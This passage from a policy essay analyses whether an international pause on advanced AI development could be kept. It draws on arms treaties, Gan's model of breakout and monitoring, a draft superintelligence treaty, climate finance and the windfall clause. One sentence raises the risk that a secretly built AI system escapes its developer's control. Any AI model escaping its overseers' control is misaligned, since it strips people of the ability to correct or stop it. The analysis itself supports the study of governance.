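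The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can escape the dilemma. The missiles it covered sat on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. American officials then realised that they could not safely give Soviet inspectors the same access, and later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken their forces.

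The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired in 2001. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. By then China, which had never joined the treaty, had built many missiles of the banned type. Still, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the treaty among the agreements that stabilised competition between East and West.

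### Do states give up only what they don't need?

Navies gave up battleships that mattered a great deal to them. American leaders saw little use for biological weapons, yet the treaty banning them suffered the worst cheating, because Soviet leaders thought the weapons were useful and nobody could inspect for violations. These cases don't support the idea that restraint holds only when the forgone weapon is of little use.

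The best counterexample is probably the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most of the 191 parties have agreed to forgo the most powerful weapon in existence. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea built them after leaving, but far more states could have done so. The states that held back got something in return, since many had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology.

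Other cases better fit the suspicion that states give up weapons they can easily do without. The international ban on blinding lasers covers a weapon that no army depended on. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each, but they could each keep 6,000, so the warheads they gave up may not have added much to their power.

The value of the forgone capability matters, but so does whether rivals can see what a state is building and whether that state has another way to do the same job. The INF Treaty left both sides with missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. AI developers lack such alternatives, so a pause would have to depend more heavily on monitoring.

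### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan examines how long such monitoring can support a pause between two countries. The leader starts six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which accounts for 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops while the follower secretly carries on, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. Those 12 months are the response window, provided the leader can restart immediately.

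Both countries stop improving their models during the pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that cheats later in the pause starts from the same capability but does research faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts cheating after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to respond.

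How much monitoring would deter a breakout depends on each country's payoffs. Gan sets these at 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, 3.2 if a country breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. If monitoring catches a breakout in time, the other country restarts and both get 1. If the chance of this is *p*, breaking out is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, so pausing is at least as good when *p* is about 32% or more.

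If inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they find it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. Reaching 32% requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed.

The countries also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing but loses 27*m* to monitoring, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An *m* of 0.056 is enough to deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below that length at month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than accept adequate monitoring.

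| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

Cooperation can last until month 25.5 if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research and both can verify it, because this makes the pause safer and so more valuable to keep. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. The pause's planned length of 36 months then sets the limit, because a follower that broke out any later could not catch up before the leader restarted anyway. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries can't sustain a pause at all. If the leader needs two months to restart, the original limit falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

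These dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the growth of computing power, the payoffs, the monitoring cost and the length of the pause, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The model also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks too, and a year's progress is enough for the leader to win, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

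The dates are less robust than the general result that a secret programme can catch up faster as long as computing power grows during a pause. More evenly matched rivals have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so a pause could not begin at the original monitoring cost. The AI Futures Project's proposal includes a five-year pause, which would require much cheaper monitoring, larger gains from cooperation or slower growth in computing power.

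Gan may also underestimate how much monitoring governments would want. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that tried to break out would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring works by making the gamble unattractive, and a government might not trust its rival to do the same calculation. Limiting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require over three times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for, even at the start. Gan's cost of monitoring also leaves out the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

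However, Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same example, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only building such AI first is decisive, the follower has much less to gain from cheating.

### What a superintelligence treaty would inspect

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed proposal for an AI treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead an agreement that could last for decades.

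States would forgo any new training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used about three times that many, so developers had already passed this limit. People could keep using existing models but could not train them much further. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

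States would also give up research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include this because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in two years a training run at the limit would produce a model as capable as one from a run nine times as large today.

The inspections would start with the chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Inspectors could then use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check the operator had described it honestly. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre and interview researchers.

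Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Large data centres are therefore somewhat like battleships, which are hard to build in secret. Research that needs only a few people and ordinary computers may be even harder to find than small clusters.

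The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. If a country had 1,000 buildings that could hide a forbidden cluster, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding it. Inspectors would therefore depend on tips from spies and whistleblowers, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum.

A more serious weakness is that the treaty's Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but a government can refuse for reasons other than hidden weapons, as Iraq did.

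The draft lets the council limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, which could slow the shrinking of the response window that Gan describes. If computing power stopped growing during a pause, the window would stop shrinking. Scher and colleagues also considered shutting down chip production or destroying existing chips, which would make a breakout much slower, but concluded that the benefit did not clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

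In August 2025, the draft assumed that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is weaker now, because by September 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. If people can use existing models to speed up forbidden research, inspectors have to check what those models are being used for as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect checking use to be much harder than checking training.

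### How AI differs from a weapon

Unlike battleships, most AI has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe that states want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. But broad limits are often the easiest to check. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but would have lost civilian cars and lorries. A low limit on everyone's AI chips would similarly sacrifice civilian uses of AI.

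Private firms build most advanced AI, so a government would have to restrain its own companies to keep a promise to a rival. This is feasible, as the United States showed in 1998 when it passed a law to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Civilian ownership can make inspections safer, since Coe and Vaynman expect an ordinary company's site to hold fewer military secrets than a base. That advantage shrinks if the company works for the armed forces or its models are useful for cyberattacks.

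An even larger difference is that a country that pauses AI saves some development costs but gives up the economic growth that better models would have brought. A state that doesn't build a battleship saves the cost of building it, and in Coe and Vaynman's model such savings help to pay for the deal.

Gan's payoffs include the savings but not the lost growth, and adding even a modest loss greatly shortens the time a pause could be sustained. Suppose each country loses growth worth 0.2 by pausing, or 8% of the original payoff from pausing together. That payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.3, and the shortest window that can support cooperation rises from 6.9 months to 10.9. The pause would then be sustainable for less than four months instead of almost 19. If the lost growth were worth 0.5, the countries could not sustain a pause, because the required window would be about 21 months.

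The calculation depends on the same assumed payoffs as the original, so it can't show how long a real pause would last. But it shows why analysts should be careful about applying the lessons of arms treaties to AI, because forgone growth reduces what countries will pay for monitoring and makes breakout more tempting.

A missile in storage rarely harms its owner, but an AI system might escape the control of the country that secretly built it. That risk should make cheating less attractive to leaders who take it seriously. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent, because it continued even after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet leaders may have expected any future accident to stay local, which AI developers can't safely assume.

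The shared danger could also make states, like firms, reluctant to punish a cheat by racing. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader at first prefers waiting to restarting, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. A pause that began in such dangerous conditions would need another penalty for cheating, such as the sanctions or surrender of AI hardware that Scher and colleagues propose.

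## Whether money can compensate for forgone capability

A developer that received the full value of a postponed model would have little reason to build it early. If someone could pay that much, restraint would depend on raising money, as cooperation does in Milinski's game. Climate finance is the largest attempt to raise money for a shared goal in this way. Richer countries provide or attract it to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate.

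### Who pays for climate finance

In 2009, developed countries promised to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and later extended the goal to 2025. They first met it in 2022, two years late, with $115.9 billion. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks the money. Its *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) gives totals of $132.8 billion for 2023 and $136.7 billion for 2024. The 2024 total includes $30.5 billion of private money that public funds helped to attract. The public part fell by 2.6% to $101.6 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026).

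The current climate finance goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, a little over twice the 2024 total. The *New collective quantified goal on climate finance* (2024), which governments negotiated under the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), sets this goal with developed countries "taking the lead" and encourages others to contribute voluntarily. It doesn't specify how much any country owes.

This makes it easy to fall short. In *A fair share of climate finance?*, Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues (2025) divided the $100 billion among 23 developed countries according to their income, population and emissions since 1990. Fifteen countries provided their share in 2023. The United States provided 41% of its share, leaving a gap of more than $26 billion, while Japan provided more than twice its own. Generous contributors can make up for stingy ones in climate finance, as they could in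 Milinski's game. But Pettinotti and colleagues count loans at their full value, and Japan can expect to be repaid much of what it provided.

Contributors can also withdraw promises. *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026), by the American environmental group NRDC, reports that the United States cancelled its remaining pledges to the Green Climate Fund in 2025. In May 2026, Britain halved a £1.6 billion pledge to the same fund, although it had signed an agreement to pay. Foreign aid as a whole fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, as governments with strained budgets prioritized other spending.

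At the UN climate summit in November 2026, governments could not agree on a baseline for their promise to triple the money for adaptation, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that the Adaptation Fund received pledges of about $50 million towards a four-year target of at least $1.2 billion.

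If an AI developer agreed to pause development in return for annual payments, and the payments stopped after two years, it could start building again but could not recover the lost time.

Most climate finance helps countries build something, such as a solar farm or a sea wall. A few schemes have instead paid a country to give something up, which is closer to paying AI developers for restraint.

### Oil left in the ground

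In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, untouched if other countries paid Ecuador half the income it would lose. A summary by the Convention on Biological Diversity gives the amount of oil as 846 million barrels and the price as at least $3.6 billion. The United Nations Development Programme set up a trust fund for the money in 2010.

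The price was low for the emissions the scheme could avoid. Deutsche Welle reported that it could keep 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere, which works out at about $9 a tonne. The price per tonne would have been higher if other producers had pumped more oil to replace Ecuador's.

By August 2013, Ecuador had received only $13 million, along with $116 million in pledges, according to Deutsche Welle. It had spent $7.3 million on fundraising. Correa cancelled the scheme and blamed the rest of the world. He said the oil was now worth $18 billion, $11 billion more than the first estimate, so half of the lost income would have been $9 billion.

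Free riding probably explains much of the failure, but Germany had another reason to refuse. Its development ministry worried about "setting a precedent for other governments", which could have asked for similar payments to leave their own oil in the ground.

Even a fully funded scheme might not have lasted, because foreign donors would have been relying on a government that later defied both its voters and an international court. Ecuadorians voted in 2023 to stop drilling in the area within a year, without any compensation, and in 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered the government to carry out their decision. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) found that the field produced an average of 1.2 million barrels a month in 2025. Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) reports that production was continuing in September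 2026.

### Replacing ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, has a much better record. China and India stayed out at first because they did not want to bear the cost of replacing ozone-damaging chemicals. In 1990, the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs". If a refrigerator factory needed new equipment to stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the fund would pay the extra cost of the change but not the factory's ordinary expenses. China and India joined after the fund was created.

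Developed countries have put more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991. Unlike climate finance, it has a formula that sets each contributor's share, and members agree on a new budget every three years. The fund also refused to pay for converting production capacity installed after July 1995, so nobody could build a CFC factory in order to be paid to convert it.

Developing countries had to end almost all their production and use of CFCs by 2010, and they largely did. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising again for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

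Money was only one reason the arrangement worked. Companies could buy effective substitutes, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join. A developing country that accepted the fund's offer gave up very little, because it still had refrigerators and kept its access to the market.

### Fuel for frozen reactors

In the Agreed Framework of 1994, the United States offered North Korea energy if it gave up its means of producing plutonium for bombs. North Korea agreed to shut down a small reactor, stop building two larger ones and close the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel. In return, it would get two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, built by an international consortium, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was complete. The reactors would cost over $4 billion, and South Korea and Japan would pay for most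 of them.

The fuel oil was meant to replace the energy that the frozen reactors would have supplied. The new reactors would have generated about 2,000 megawatts, nearly eight times as much as the three reactors North Korea was giving up. The extra capacity can be seen as compensation for giving up the plutonium.

The freeze lasted eight years, monitored by international inspectors, and the two larger reactors never ran. But the consortium fell far behind schedule, and fuel deliveries were often late because the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them. In 2002, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon.

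The deal lasted as long as it did partly because both sides delivered in stages and inspectors could see the reactors. It failed partly because energy could replace the electricity from the reactors but not the security that North Korean leaders expected from a bomb. This gave them an incentive to take the payment and look for another way to get a bomb.

### What a buyer of AI restraint would face

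These cases suggest that compensation works best when what a party gives up has a known and limited value, when the party can get a substitute and can't inflate the baseline, and when little of the value comes from being ahead of others. Three cases are too few to prove this, and Yasuní met several of the conditions but failed because hardly anyone paid. Still, AI looks difficult on all four conditions.

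| | Yasuní oil | Ozone-depleting chemicals | North Korean plutonium | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the value known and limited? | Limited by the size of the field, but it changed with the oil price | Yes | For the electricity, not for the bomb | No |
| Is there a substitute? | Other sources of income | Yes | For the electricity only | For some uses |
| Is the baseline hard to inflate? | Mostly | Yes, after the cut-off date | Mostly | No |
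| Is there little positional value? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Nobody knows what a cancelled model would have earned, but the sums are large. By the rough upper estimate given earlier, a six-week delay could reduce Anthropic's revenue by $3.8 billion in a single quarter, which is more than Ecuador asked for to leave its oil in the ground permanently.

The price also depends on what rivals do. In the earlier example of two firms facing a 50% chance of disaster, a firm whose rival waits earns 1 if it waits too and 1.36 on average if it advances, so it would want at least 0.36 to wait. If the rival advances, the firm would earn 0.82 by advancing and 0.30 by waiting, so it would want at least 0.52. A buyer would therefore do better to pay only if all the firms wait. But any firm could then hold out for more, since the others' restraint would achieve little without its own.

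AI developers could replace some of what they would give up by continuing to sell current models or by building specialised systems for tasks such as drug discovery. But neither would give them the same income or influence as a more capable general model.

A developer could inflate the baseline by announcing a training run it never intended to start, then accepting payment to cancel it. Something similar happened in a UN carbon market that paid chemical factories to destroy their waste HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories produced significantly less of the gas in periods when they could not earn credits for destroying it. Payments for AI restraint might likewise attract new companies that threaten to race.

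A buyer could set a cut-off date, as the Multilateral Fund did, and pay a developer only for idling chips it already owned on that date. Inspectors could count the chips, but better methods would still let developers get more from the chips they kept running. The developer could also spend the payment on more chips and end the pause in a stronger position, so the buyer would need to restrict how the developer used the money.

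Lost positional value is harder to compensate for, because money can replace a developer's lost income without restoring its position relative to competitors. If all the leading developers stop together, each loses less of that position, but then they may not need an outsider to pay them to stop.

Deposits could achieve the same result at lower cost. Suppose each firm in the example deposits more than 0.36 with a neutral party and forfeits it by advancing. Neither firm can then gain by breaking a pause that the other keeps, and both get their money back if they comply. This would make restraint a conditional contribution of money. Someone would still have to detect a violation and keep the deposit out of reach of a firm that had just become very powerful.

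### The windfall clause

Developers could also reduce the temptation to race by agreeing in advance to share what the winner gets. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one such agreement in 2020, the windfall clause, in which a developer commits to donating a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. Signing costs little today because the developer pays nothing unless it earns such profits.

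*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this idea to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, each firm has a score equal to its capability minus its level of safety, *s*, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1,

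where Δ is its lead in capability and *e* is the enmity between firms. A larger lead gives it more room for precautions. Greater enmity gives it less, because a rival that hates losing will cut more corners to overtake it.

Now suppose that the winner must donate a share *τ* of its prize. Let *d* measure how firms feel about the donations, from 0 if they value them as much as keeping the money to 1 if they consider them as bad as a disaster. Winner and loser value the donated part equally, so they compete only over the part that the winner keeps. The clause reduces their effective enmity to

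*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If *d* is 0.2, a pledge to donate half of the prize lowers that chance to 28%, and a pledge of about 65% removes it. The larger pledge raises the leader's average payoff from 0.40 to 0.87, even though the leader gives most of the prize away, because the leader no longer risks losing everything.

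The clause helps firms most when competition is most dangerous. Before they know who is ahead, firms benefit from pledging the whole prize if *d* is less than 1 minus the average payoff they expect without a clause. A more dangerous race lowers that payoff and so raises the limit on *d*, which means firms can accept donations they like less. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the limit is about 0.42 for two firms and 0.67 for five.

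In the model, even a firm that discovers it is ahead often has good reason to stay in the agreement. The leader in the example would gain from a suitable clause as long as *d* was below about 0.71. The paper also proposes that the clause take effect only if all competitors sign, so that no firm has to commit alone.

These results depend on firms responding strongly to a fall in enmity, and on a prize that is "divisible and fungible", meaning that the winner can split it up and exchange it like money. They also require the winner to keep its promise after winning. The paper acknowledges that a winner may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. It argues that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit, but this incentive doesn't guarantee that they can.

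### Sharing benefits with those who wait

Developers could make sharing more credible by starting before anyone has won. If the two firms in the earlier example each owned half of the other, both would always earn the average of their profits. At a 50% risk of disaster, a firm that advanced alone would then get 0.83 on average instead of 1.36, so it would rather wait with its rival. Shared ownership lowers the risk above which a firm is deterred from advancing alone from 63% to about 40%. Competition authorities would probably object, for reasons that the subscribers' lawsuit makes clear.

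Governments could offer countries that wait a share of the medicines, economic growth or tax revenue that advanced AI produces elsewhere. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a related strategy in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Such an offer might persuade countries with little chance of leading. It is less attractive to China, because the coalition would share the benefits but keep the lead.

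Sharing access to the models themselves is more difficult. A country that uses a foreign model over the internet can lose access overnight, so it may hesitate to rely on one for anything important. A copy of the weights would solve that problem, but the recipient could use it to build a more capable model. The follower in Gan's example already makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so this kind of sharing could speed up a secret programme. Medicines and money are safer to share, but they do less to reassure a government that fears for its security.

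### Payment and military power

A government may refuse any payment for giving up a military lead, because money is of little use to a country that can't defend itself. North Korea's behaviour is consistent with this. This objection to compensation probably holds for direct payments between the United States and China, since neither would be likely to accept a sum the other could afford if it expected the deal to leave it permanently weaker.

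Sharing the gains can still help by making a lead less valuable. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10% risk of disaster if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If the winner has to give half of its gains to the loser, this happens at about 5%. At a 15% risk, sharing the gains equally also lowers the confidence a side needs in its rival from 63% to 31%.

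The effect is smaller if the winner can't share military power. If such power makes up half of the prize and the winner shares half of the rest, winning is worth a quarter less than before, and a side needs to be 47% confident at the same level of risk.

Who gives up capability first also matters. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to place nuclear technology under an international authority and eventually give up its bombs. The Soviet Union would have to stop its own work first, while the United States kept its bombs until controls were in place. Soviet leaders refused to depend on a promise they could not enforce.

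A country asked to wait while a rival develops superintelligence would have even more reason to refuse, because a rival with a decisive lead could break its promise to share without fear of punishment. If the rival shared in stages, like the fuel deliveries to North Korea, the waiting country could resume development as soon as a delivery failed to arrive, but this would protect it only if it could still catch up in time.
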